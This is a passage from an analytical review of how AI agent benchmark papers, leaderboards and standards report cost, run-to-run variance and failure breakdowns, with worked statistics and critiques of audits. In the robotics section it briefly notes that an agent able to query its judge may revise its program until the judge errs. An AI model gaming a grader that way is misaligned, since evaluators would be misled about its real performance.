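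Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured disclosure, not the quality of the work. They gave zeros only for omissions and found no false statements. They therefore expect software that records the details automatically to help more than stricter peer review. They publish a template for a file that the harness would write after each run, recording tokens, tool calls, time, cost and six kinds of failure.

The harness field, which doesn't apply to the single-answer tests, slightly raises the agent papers' average, although the audit suggests that it lowers it. The agent papers average 0.44 on that field, and their overall mean would be 0.36 without it. They score lower overall than the single-answer papers because of cost, identity and failure breakdowns, but slightly higher on inference settings.

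### Scores that break the audit's own rules

A single auditor scored all twelve papers in one pass, so there is no measure of agreement between auditors. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that another auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Their published rules and notes are detailed enough to check the scores against, and in several places the scores don't follow them.

The text states that all eight agent papers scored 0.5 for identity, but the table gives AgentBench a 1. To get full marks for inference settings, a paper must report the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The SWE-bench paper reports both but scores 0.5 because it doesn't name the software that ran its open-weight model. AgentBench scores 1 despite omitting the same detail.

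The scoring rules for cost also vary between benchmarks. SWE-bench gets no credit for reporting the computing time used to train a model, on the grounds that training isn't part of the evaluation, but MBPP gets full marks for reporting the computing used in training and its carbon emissions. Without that mark, the average cost score for single-answer tests would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

The most important inconsistency is in the scores for failure breakdowns. Under the written rules, a paper that discusses failures without counting them gets 0. SWE-bench gets 0 for such a discussion, but WebArena, VisualWebArena and Mind2Web get 0.5. Applying the rule to all four would lower the agent papers' average for failure breakdowns from 0.31 to 0.13. AgentBench, whose table mostly counts how rollouts ended, would then be the only agent paper to score above 0.

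### Checking the zeros for MLE-bench and OSWorld

The web versions of the MLE-bench and OSWorld papers failed to load, so the auditor scored them from their abstracts and the introductory pages of their repositories. Both got zero for cost and for failures.

The audit is wrong to give MLE-bench a zero for cost, because the paper's token counts alone meet the audit's standard. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per run of 75 machine learning competitions. That is 1.7 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens per competition. The paper also calculates that a full run takes 1,800 GPU hours, or 24 per competition.

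The paper gives token counts for only one of the six agents in its main results table, and it puts them in the limitations section. With a single attempt per competition, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. GPT-4o, in the same scaffold, won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions when it had six attempts at each. Readers can't tell which option is cheaper without token counts for GPT-4o.

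The zero for failures is more defensible, but the paper's results table contains more about failures than the score suggests. It lists how often each agent submitted something and how often the submission was valid. Subtracting these rates gives a simple breakdown:

| Result of the attempt | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Invalid submission | 15.8% | 15.6% |
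| Valid submission, no medal | 46.2% | 65.9% |
| Medal | 8.7% | 16.9% |

o1-preview won almost twice as many medals, but much of its lead came from submitting valid work more often. Among valid submissions, the medal rates were 16% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1-preview. A developer could therefore have gained a good deal by getting GPT-4o to submit something every time.

Chan and colleagues also describe some causes of failure. Agents ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk, which ended the attempt early. Two general-purpose scaffolds sometimes stopped within minutes although they had 24 hours. One of them, MLAB, often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context. The researchers don't report in the main text how often each problem occurred, so the paper scores 0 under the written rule. It would have scored 0.5 under the more lenient rule applied to WebArena.

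The paper's greatest strength is its reporting of repeated runs and standard errors, which the audit doesn't score. Chan and colleagues ran most agents three times, o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times, and they give a standard error with every rate. The standard error of o1-preview's medal rate is 1.1 percentage points, which matches a formula that treats all 1,200 attempts (16 runs on 75 competitions) as independent. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty in its medal rate on those 75 competitions, because it includes differences in difficulty between them. For machine learning competitions in general, the standard error should be larger and could be as high as 4.3 points.

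The evidence on OSWorld is less clear. The main results table in *OSWorld* (2024) lists success rates for each agent and type of task, with no costs or error bars. The paper states a limit of 15 steps per task. It also gives a median human time of 112 seconds, but the table has no times for agents. The table fits the audit's score of zero for cost, though the auditor never checked the paper's appendices. The zero for failures looks doubtful, because the paper includes a qualitative analysis of the kind that earned other papers 0.5.

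OSWorld's results table has no error bars. Its five highest overall success rates lie between 11.2% and 12.2%. With 369 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the order of those five could easily be due to chance.

Correcting MLE-bench's cost score and applying the written rules to the inconsistent scores described above would lower the average for single-answer tests from 0.66 to 0.56. The agent average would stay at 0.38 because the changes to it cancel out. Agent papers would still disclose less than single-answer papers, but the gap would shrink by about a third.

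### About one paper in five reports cost

A much larger review gives a better estimate of how often benchmark papers report cost. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing benchmarks could help government bodies decide where to use agents. They argue that these bodies need to know what an agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. They searched arXiv and the proceedings of several major conferences and found about 1,300 papers matching the keywords "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". Of the papers they assessed, 20.7% report cost, 1.9% report a measure of fairness and 77.6% report neither.

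A language model labelled the papers. It first screened for those that introduce a benchmark and concern agents. It then answered a set of questions, including whether the benchmark measures the computing resources, time or money spent on tasks. For each screening question, it wrote a one-sentence analysis before choosing "yes", "no" or "unknown".

To check the labels, the team selected 54 papers and had two people read each one. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. On cost, agreement was 0.64 between the two people and a perfect 1.00 between the model and the human labels. The second comparison used only labels on which both people agreed, which removes the hard cases, and the team had revised the model's instructions until its answers matched the human ones well enough. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model reads better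 than people do.

The perfect score is also based on very few papers that report cost. The published percentages are consistent with a comparison of 33 papers, two of which the model labelled as reporting cost. This is reasonable evidence that the model seldom labels a paper as reporting cost when it doesn't, but two papers are too few to show how often the model misses a token count in an appendix. It is also unclear how much of each paper the model read. The team downloaded full texts, but two of the published prompts describe the input as a title and abstract, and the prompt about cost doesn't specify the input.

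The 20.7% is probably a share of the papers that passed the screening, but Rystrøm and colleagues don't state the size of that set in the text. They give two totals, 1,304 and 1,312, and the published shares fit neither, so the 20.7% doesn't mean about 270 papers. Only one paper reports both cost and fairness, and with that overlap no whole numbers of papers out of either total give 20.7%, 1.9% and 77.6%. A smaller base would make sense, since many papers that match the keywords don't introduce an agent benchmark.

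The two audits' results are compatible, though one found that none of eight papers reported cost and the other found that about one in five did. If 20.7% of all agent benchmark papers report cost, a random sample of eight would contain none that do about 16% of the time. Counting MLE-bench correctly raises the smaller audit's result to one in eight, which is closer to the larger review's. The eight were also famous papers from 2023 and 2024, while the larger review includes papers from 2025. By then, critics such as Kapoor and colleagues had already been asking for cost figures, so newer papers may report cost more often.

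The best available estimate is therefore that one in five agent benchmark papers measure some kind of cost. The share that report cost usefully is probably lower, because measuring any kind of cost was enough for a "yes". MLE-bench, for example, gives a token count for only one of its six agents. That could earn a "yes", but it doesn't let readers compare the cost of any two agents.

### Error bars in 445 benchmark papers

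The largest audit of statistics in benchmark papers covers language model benchmarks in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 46,000 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model excluded most of those, and 29 experts reviewed the remainder and kept 445. The experts answered questions about what each benchmark claims to measure, how its developers chose the tasks and how they analysed the results.

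Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The audit's recommendations shorten this to "any statistical testing", but some of the 71 may not have run a test, since reporting a standard deviation next to each score could be enough to count.

The reliability of this figure is unknown. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, but the published table of their agreement covers 30 questions and omits the one about statistics. Reviewers answered that question in their own words, and a second reviewer then sorted the answers into categories. Average agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a version of kappa that assumes random guessers would choose every answer equally often. It ranged from near-perfect on whether a benchmark is publicly available to very low on whether its tasks resemble real use.

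The audit doesn't separate error bars based on repeated runs from those based on the choice of questions, but a paper that reported the spread between runs should have counted among the 16% that gave an uncertainty estimate. So if the coding is right, at most 16% of these papers reported run-level variance, and the share is probably lower. Most of the 445 papers aren't about agents, so the share among agent papers could be different.

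No audit described here gives a direct figure for how often agent papers report variation between runs. Rystrøm and colleagues considered including robustness, and their draft instructions to the model covered consistency across repeated runs, but they dropped the item because papers defined robustness too differently. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask how many attempts an agent made at each task and how the evaluators combined them, but not how much the results varied. As a result, MLE-bench and OSWorld both get 0.5 for inference settings, although MLE-bench repeats its experiments and gives standard errors, while OSWorld has a results table without any.

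A future audit could ask how many times the evaluators ran each agent and whether they published the spread or the individual results. Both questions are easier to answer consistently than one about robustness.

### Many papers discuss failures, but few count them

The twelve papers in the audit averaged 0.31 for reporting on failures. At least seven of the eight agent papers discuss why agents failed, but they mostly lack evidence of how common each problem was. SWE-bench has case studies, MLE-bench and OSWorld have qualitative analyses, and WebArena, VisualWebArena and Mind2Web earned 0.5 for theirs. Only AgentBench sorts the outcomes into named categories and counts them, in a table.

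Other reviews add little on this point. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers analyse common errors and check whether those errors come from the ability the benchmark is meant to test, but they don't count how many papers do this. They use GSM8K as an example and note that it has no error analysis, which agrees with its score of zero in the smaller audit.

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and sorted the measures in each into four groups. Technical measures appeared in 83% of papers, safety and governance measures in 53%, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Efficiency is counted in the technical group and failure rates in the safety group, so these percentages don't show how many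 papers reported either one.

But a paper counts towards a group if it meets any one of several criteria. A paper that reports only accuracy counts as technical, so the 83% could include many papers with no efficiency measure. Similarly, a paper can count towards the safety group by testing fairness, without reporting any failure rates. The figures therefore show only that at most 83% of the papers reported efficiency and at most 53% reported failure rates. A failure rate also gives much less information than a failure breakdown, since it can be just the headline score subtracted from 100%.

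Some of the percentages are also hard to reconcile. Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% overall. The overall share can't be lower than both unless a third group has a much lower share. The figures for human-centred measures have the same problem, at 34% of academic papers, 57% of industry papers and 30% overall. Some percentages may be out of the 84 papers accepted for the review and others out of the 138 screened. The sample includes industry reports as well as benchmark papers, so even corrected figures wouldn't describe benchmark papers alone.

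The paper's main argument, which depends less on these details, is that evaluators measure what is easy to automate and neglect whether people trust an agent or can fit it into their work. Only 15% of the papers combined technical and human-centred measures. Token counts and error bars still matter if this argument is right, because an airline that cares mainly about how customers respond to an agent also needs to know what it costs and how it fails.

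When papers do count failures by category, readers need to know how reliably the failures were categorized. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. One human and three language models coded the papers independently and agreed closely on whether each paper reported such a measure (alpha = 0.83).

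Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, and some were already known for using unsuitable measures, so the share can't be extended to the whole field. The absence isn't always a fault, because a benchmark that grades with a fixed rule, such as a set of software tests, has no second rater to compare. It is more worrying in papers that rely on people or LLM judges to label logs, because readers can't tell whether another rater would have produced the same breakdown.

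## What papers, leaderboards and developers leave out when they report results

Many agent scores come from papers that use an existing benchmark to show that a new method works. Omissions matter a good deal in these papers because their main claim is usually that one number is higher than another. In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) checked what the papers behind ten published methods had reported, then trained and tested all ten methods themselves, so readers can compare what each paper left out with how well its method did.

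### Ten methods for training agents

All ten methods train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. It gives every step of an attempt the same credit, even though a successful attempt may contain useless steps.

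The newer methods add self-distillation. During training, a copy of the model receives extra information, such as written advice about the task, and estimates the probability that it would have written each of the agent's tokens. Most of the methods use these estimates to decide which tokens or steps deserve more credit. The agent doesn't receive the extra information when it is tested.

Zhong and colleagues found 47 papers on distillation for agents in a 90-day period of 2026. They chose ten methods to test and checked the original papers for each. The papers reported repeated evaluations for one method, an analysis of training failures for five, and measurements of how much computing they used for three, but no method had all three. Two of the methods come from the same paper, so the counts by paper are one, four and three out of nine.

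The ten methods are meant to be representative, but they aren't a random sample, so "one in ten" is not an estimate for the whole field. A paper that gets no credit for failure analysis may still report something about training. *AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, plots its agent's success during training but gets no credit because it doesn't analyse failures.

### Seventy-two identical numbers

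The papers on two of the methods, PCSD and AgentOPSD, included none of the three items. Both test a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores in a text-based simulation, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *PCSD* (Lv, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 75.0% for GRPO and 84.4% for SDAR, the next-best method.

Eight rows of baseline results, 72 numbers in all, are identical in both papers, although one team trained on A100 chips and the other on H800s. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely. The two papers have an author and a company in common, so the teams may have shared results, or both may have copied them from an earlier paper. Either way, the second comparison adds no new evidence about how good GRPO is. Zhong and colleagues note that most comparisons in this field reuse baseline scores, so a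 difference in test conditions can look like progress.

The published percentages suggest that methods were tested on different selections of ALFWorld tasks. GRPO's results on the six kinds of task fit a test of 128 tasks, including 8 that involve looking at an object under a lamp, of which it solved 5 (62.5%). PCSD solved 63.6% of the lamp tasks, which is impossible with 8 tasks but fits 7 out of 11. The 3-billion-parameter version of AgentOPSD solved 68.8%, which is also impossible with 8 tasks but fits 11 out of 16.

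The different mix can't explain PCSD's lead over GRPO. Reweighting GRPO's results to the mix PCSD probably faced would change GRPO's score by at most about 5 points, and PCSD leads by 15.6. The same reweighting would probably raise SDAR's score by 1 to 3 points, which matters more because PCSD leads SDAR by only 6.2.

With 128 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points for a score of 90.6% and 3.2 points for a score of 84.4%. If the two agents faced different tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points. PCSD's lead over GRPO is therefore much larger than chance in a single test would explain, but its lead over SDAR is not. The papers could have included these error bars without running anything again.

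Missing error bars also affect how researchers explain their own results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD scored 89.1% on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, which lowered the score to between 78.9% and 85.9%, and treated the drops as evidence that each part helps. They also varied a setting that controls how quickly the method discounts earlier steps. Moving it from 0.95 to 0.9 lowered the score to 82.0%, yet they conclude that the method isn't particularly sensitive to it. If a drop of 3.2 points is enough to show that a component works, a drop of 7.1 points is enough to show that this setting matters. The shaded bands on their charts of these settings show how much a smoothed curve fluctuates locally, not how much results vary across repeated experiments.

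### Testing all ten again

Zhong and colleagues trained GRPO and the ten newer methods on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and Search-QA (questions that require a search engine). They used Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, which gives 12 settings and 132 training runs. The runs took 12,124 GPU-hours in total, or about 11.5 hours per run on eight GPUs. They tested every finished agent eight times on the same tasks with different random seeds.

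The table combines the results with what each original paper reported. The mean score weights the 12 settings equally, and training time is relative to GRPO.

| Method | Reported in its paper | Mean score | Difference from GRPO | Wins, losses, ties | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCSD | none of the three | 54.3 | +4.6 | 6, 5, 1 | 1.17 |
| AgentOPSD | none of the three | 51.3 | +1.7 | 6, 5, 1 | 1.19 |
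| GRPO | (baseline) | 49.7 | | | 1.00 |
| OCSD | repeats, cost | 49.5 | −0.2 | 6, 6, 0 | 1.00 |
| RLSD | failures | 46.5 | −3.1 | 6, 6, 0 | 1.21 |
| SDAR | failures | 46.3 | −3.4 | 3, 8, 1 | 1.18 |
| OVCSD | cost | 46.2 | −3.5 | 5, 7, 0 | 1.37 |
| ICSD | cost | 44.8 | −4.9 | 7, 4, 1 | 1.29 |
| ADRS | failures | 44.6 | −5.1 | 3, 8, 1 | 1.10 |
| GRPO+OPSD | failures | 43.1 | −6.6 | 6, 5, 1 | 1.16 |
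| Skill-SD | failures | 39.5 | −10.2 | 5, 6, 1 | 1.15 |

Only PCSD and AgentOPSD beat GRPO on average, and they are the two methods whose papers reported none of the three items. A missing error bar or cost figure therefore leaves readers unable to tell whether a claim is true, but doesn't show that it is false. Two papers are also far too few to suggest that omitting these items is a good sign.

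The new results don't show that the other eight original claims were false. Zhong and colleagues used newer models than the PCSD and AgentOPSD papers did, and trained for 100 steps where Lv and colleagues had used 150. Zhong's team took settings from the original papers where they could, but had to choose some themselves for benchmarks the original teams hadn't tried. The developers of a losing method could reasonably reply that it needed more tuning.

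### One training run per setting

Zhong and colleagues trained each method only once per setting. Their eight random seeds show how much a trained agent's score varies across repeated tests, but not how much a second training run would change the agent, as they say in an appendix. This limitation is important because Sahu and Pandey's five training runs of one agent produced success rates from 0% to 86%.

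With the smallest model, RLSD's success rate on ALFWorld was 75.0% at training step 95 and 46.4% at step 100, where training ended. The eight final tests averaged 46.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That small standard deviation is correct for the finished agent, but stopping training five steps earlier would have given a score almost 30 points higher.

Single runs also have a large effect on the averages. PCSD beat GRPO by 43.8 points on ALFWorld with the smallest model, and that setting accounts for 80% of PCSD's total gain. Excluding it, PCSD's average lead falls to 1.0 point and AgentOPSD's to 0.1. GRPO may have had an unlucky training run there, or the newer methods may help small models with household tasks. Seven of the ten methods beat GRPO in this setting, which slightly favours the second explanation, but training GRPO several more times would be a much better test.

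Bad luck may also have hurt some of the losing methods. RLSD scored zero on WebShop with the largest model, where GRPO scored 70.0%. In the other 11 settings, RLSD beat GRPO by an average of 2.9 points. Without its worst setting, OVCSD would also beat GRPO, by 2.5 points. Ranking methods without their bad results would be unfair, since a tendency to collapse is a serious fault. But a single collapse doesn't show whether a method fails in one run out of two or one out of fifty.

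Treating the 12 differences from GRPO as a sample of possible settings gives a standard error of 3.8 points for PCSD's average lead and 2.7 for AgentOPSD's. Neither lead is clearly different from zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that no method reliably beats GRPO in every setting, but weak evidence about which method is best.

The ScienceWorld results with the smallest model add almost nothing to the comparison. GRPO and seven of the other methods all scored 0.83 there, which accounts for all seven ties in the table. Each had a standard deviation of 0.00 over eight tests, a sign that the agents had learned very little.

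### Collapses and costs behind a good final score

The final score can also hide large drops during training. On ALFWorld with the 4-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD reached 60.0% at step 35, stayed at or below 4.3% from step 45 to step 70, and then recovered to 79.3% by the end. Anyone who stopped the run at step 60 would have concluded that the method had failed. Of all 132 runs, nine finished at least 20 points below their best earlier score.

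An agent's accuracy may collapse only at a particular temperature. OVCSD's smallest Search-QA agent finished training with 1.3% accuracy at temperature 0, but on the same 3,125 questions it averaged 33.2% at temperature 0.4, slightly better than GRPO. This difference is far larger than the usual run-to-run variation, and a paper that reported either number without the temperature would mislead its readers.

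In 112 of 120 comparisons, the newer method took longer to train than GRPO, and in 58 of those it also scored lower. One reason is that failing agents can use more actions, which makes training take longer. On ALFWorld with the 4-billion-parameter model, the GRPO+OPSD agent ended up solving almost no tasks and used an average of 49 of its 50 allowed actions late in training, while the GRPO agent used about 18. Training took 24 hours with GRPO+OPSD and 15 with GRPO.

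Zhong and colleagues also compared the methods after the same training time instead of the same number of steps. On ALFWorld, AgentOPSD's average over the three model sizes fell from 68.1% to 37.6%, well below GRPO's 58.1%. Much of this drop probably comes from the 4-billion-parameter run, since AgentOPSD would have completed only roughly 65 of its 100 steps in GRPO's training time, which is in the middle of the collapse. On WebShop, PCSD fell from 73.2% to 63.8%, compared with GRPO's 68.2%. This smaller reversal has no such obvious explanation.

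One published cost claim held up fairly well. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (2026), the paper behind OCSD, breaks down the time for each training step and concludes that the method is about as efficient as GRPO. The new measurements agree on average, with a ratio of 0.999. But the original breakdown was for a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, and in the closest new setting OCSD took 19% longer. That setting used a different model and different chips, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a cost measured in one setting may not apply to another.

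Researchers can speed up reinforcement learning by making each rollout faster or by getting the model to learn as much from fewer rollouts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compared 80 methods and found that only 12 reported both kinds of gain. Some of the others may have measured both and improved only one. But if a paper gives only the speed of each rollout, readers can't tell whether the model needs more rollouts to reach the same quality.

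### What "three runs" can mean

"Repeated evaluation" can mean repeating the training, the rollouts or only the grading. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of how agents use tools and stored skills, lists 70 studies and separates independent agent runs from repeated ratings and statistical resampling.

For its main results, StableToolBench, a test of tool use, had each model attempt the tasks once and graded that one set of attempts three times. The spread among the three grades shows how consistent the grader is, but not whether the agent would succeed again. A reader who saw a mean and a standard deviation "over three evaluations" could easily think the agent had been run three times.

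The register also includes a study of a method that stores workflows from earlier web tasks and reuses them. The study reports success rates, step counts and a token breakdown, but its description of the experiments doesn't give the number of attempts per task. The experiments used a temperature of 0, but repeated runs are still necessary at that setting.

### Agents that attack computers

Papers on hacking agents report more. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers, published up to May 2025, about agents that look for and exploit security weaknesses. The papers describe 18 agents and their evaluations.

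The review's table lists dollar costs for ten of the 18 evaluations and token counts for five, but the review states elsewhere that eight papers recorded token counts and used them to estimate costs. Even eight of 18 would be a much larger share than the one in five that Rystrøm and colleagues found among papers that introduce agent benchmarks.

Repeated runs are also common. The review's table lists the number of runs for 14 evaluations. The average is 4.6, and 12 of the evaluations used more than one run. The review doesn't record how many papers published the spread between runs. The typical benchmark in this field has only 15 tasks, which limits how much repetition helps. If an agent solves half the tasks, and half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from chance, five runs leave a standard error of 10 percentage points, and more runs could not reduce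 it below 9.

Every paper's own authors analysed the agent's errors. The table lists only about eight evaluations as classifying errors, so many of the analyses probably consist of examples and discussion. Half of the evaluations don't state a limit on steps or time. The stated limits range from 15 to 60 steps or from 10 minutes to 48 hours, and an agent stopped after 15 steps may look much weaker than the same agent allowed 60.

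Security researchers may report costs more often because they want to know whether an agent is cheaper than a human tester. They may also examine errors more often because they test agents on a handful of machines and can read every log. The review shows that both practices can become normal in a research field.

### Agents that write programs for robots

Testing is much more expensive when an agent's program has to move a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) surveys agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial equipment. It lists five things that reports rarely state: cost, variance, how often the judge that decides whether a program worked is wrong, whether the agent could see or query that judge, and how well results in a simulator predict results on a real robot.

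A cost figure can be misleading if it covers only some of the expenses. A full run of Eurekaverse, a system in which a language model writes training environments for robots, needs about $15 of language model calls and about 24 hours on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Even at 50 cents per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $96, so reporting only the language model cost would leave out most of the expense.

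Judge errors are a bigger problem in robotics than in software, where tests usually come with the code. On FailBench, a test of models that watch a robot and decide whether it succeeded, the best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge identifies correctly. Suppose both shares are 77%. A robot that really succeeds 90% of the time would then score 72%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would score 55%. The judge would shrink a real lead of 30 points to about 16, and more runs wouldn't correct this.

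The success rule can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot attempts in which, about a quarter of the time, a success condition was missing from the instructions or a rule contradicted them. A report that gives the agent's failure rate without the judge's error rate presents all such cases as failures by the agent.

A report should state whether the agent could use the judge while it was working. An agent that can query the judge may keep changing its program until the judge makes a mistake, and the score may then reflect the judge's weaknesses more than the robot's performance.

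### Leaderboards and product announcements

Leaderboards and AI companies have their own reporting practices. The 2026 examples below illustrate some of these practices but aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common any of them is.

OpenAI and Cursor now publish how much time or money some of their scores took. These figures help a customer choose a setting, but they don't show whether a rerun would give the same score.

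Among the leaderboards, Artificial Analysis and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard report cost alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Neon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. But Neon also cost about half as much per task, so a buyer who considered the two equally good would probably still choose Neon.

Terminal-Bench reports more of the listed items. Submissions with 445 rollouts attempted each task about five times, and the leaderboard publishes confidence intervals for the variation between runs. simonw also used its public records to count timeouts and other errors, but readers needed that outside analysis to see how much the treatment of errors could change the ranking.

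SWE-bench publishes results for each task, so anyone can compare two agents on the same tasks. But the standard form for submitting a patch has no field for cost or steps, so a team that recorded both would have nowhere to enter them.

Failure counts are probably the easiest item to add, because some of the programs that Masters and colleagues audited already log them, though not beside the score. A developer who copies the last line of such a program's output into an announcement may leave out the failures unintentionally.

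## Reporting standards and what they cost to follow

Other omissions are deliberate, usually to save money. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist at the end of each paper. Question 7 is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) answered "No" for *A Matter of TASTE*, explaining that more runs would have cost too much in API fees (what providers charge for model calls) and that pass^k already captures variation between attempts.

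The paper that introduces τᶜ-Bench presents a method for generating harder tasks for customer service agents. The benchmark has 278 tasks made with this method, set in an airline, a shop and a phone company, and the paper tests 11 pairings of an agent with a model that plays the customer. Generating the tasks cost $725 and the evaluation cost $520. The paper reports pass^3 only for the 50 airline tasks, so the other 228 seem to have been run once each.

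If the $520 covers only the new tasks, it paid for about 4,060 rollouts at 13 cents each. Two more attempts at each of the 228 tasks would then have cost about $640 and raised the total bill by half. If the $520 also covers the original τ²-Bench tasks that the team ran for comparison, each rollout cost less, and the extra attempts would have cost less too.

Error bars would have required no extra runs, because one run over many tasks is enough to calculate them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% on the original shop tasks and 44% on the new ones. The standard error of that difference is 5.6 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Scores fell in 31 of 33 such comparisons, which supports the paper's main claim that the new tasks are harder. But in one comparison GPT-5.2 fell only from 69% to 61%, and that 8-point drop has a standard error of 6.3 points, so it could easily be luck. Pass^3 scores need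 error bars too, since Gemini 3 Flash's 22% on the new airline tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

### Why evaluators skip repeats and logs

Nine runs on 500 tasks would cost about $590 at 13 cents a rollout, or about $70,000 at the $15.47 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2 on its coding index. Cost is therefore a good reason for some teams not to repeat an evaluation, but a weak one for others, and readers can't tell which applies unless the paper gives the cost per task.

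Waiting time is a smaller problem. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tested agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks, and each run took about 3.5 hours with three tasks in progress at once. Nine runs would take about 32 hours, mostly unattended. The grading rubrics had already taken about 150 hours of human work.

Reading logs takes far more labour. At 20 minutes per log, one person would need about 167 hours to read a single run of 500 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is rare because doing it well takes time and money, and few people are held to account for skipping it. CAISI has helped shape Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that uses language models to search logs. Such tools reduce the labour but don't remove it.

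Even at NeurIPS, the penalty for omitting error bars is small. The guidelines warn that reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably on whether the paper's claims match its results, or on whether others could reproduce its experiments, but they give no such warning for error bars. In recent editions, the instructions even list missing error bars as an example of an acceptable "No", provided the authors explain that computing them would be too expensive. A harsher rule might have tempted Keren and colleagues to answer "Yes" because they report pass^3. But the lenient rule gives authors little reason to include error bars, which may undermine their headline claim by showing that the improvement could be chance.

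Companies face even less pressure, because nobody reviews a product announcement before it appears. Kirgis and colleagues want the public to expect logs with every model release, even if access to some must be restricted. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems, so that an evaluator who ignored a documented flaw would have to explain why.

### What each standard requires

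The NeurIPS checklist is the only standard described here that authors have to fill in. Besides covering error bars, it asks authors in Question 8 to report the computing resources used for each experiment and to say whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for instance on failed experiments. Keren and colleagues also answered "No" to this question, because they gave costs for their main experiments but not for the supplementary ones. The checklist has no question about why an agent failed.

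The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), mainly covers whether a benchmark's tasks are solvable and whether its grader is right. Its reporting section includes confidence intervals and the score of a trivial agent. Running a trivial agent costs almost nothing and can reveal a lot. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because doing nothing was the right answer to many requests.

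NIST's January 2026 draft is voluntary. NIST took comments on it until the end of March, and other official guidance still linked to that version in July. The center that wrote the draft has since changed its name, but it still describes its standards work as voluntary on its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty and consider publishing results for each task as well as the average. It treats releasing logs as an emerging practice, and the number of attempts per task as a setting to choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers objected to that last point because they wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

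The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, who often have little money. The guidance refers people who test agents to the NIST draft, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and other documents. One Network member has gone further on error bars. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends including confidence intervals in almost all evaluations.

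With shared record formats, software collects the details, so nobody has to fill in a form. Examples include rollout cards and the twelve-paper audit's template for a file written after each run. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds the evaluation card, designed after a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The card combines published results, benchmark descriptions and model information into one record, then flags what is missing.

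| Standard | Variance | Cost | Failures | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars or tests for the main claims | Computing resources, including unreported experiments | No question | Authors must answer, but can answer "No" |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Confidence intervals or similar | No item | Faults in tasks and graders | None |
| NIST draft | Uncertainty, and results for each task | A factor in planning | Release of logs, as an emerging practice | None |
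| ISED post | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | No item | Errors in grading | None |
| Evaluation cards | Differences between reports of the same score | No dedicated flag | No dedicated flag | No compulsory fields, but gaps are public |

None of the five standards clearly requires a table of the reasons an agent failed. An evaluator could follow all of them and still publish a score with a good confidence interval but no explanation of what went wrong in the failed rollouts.

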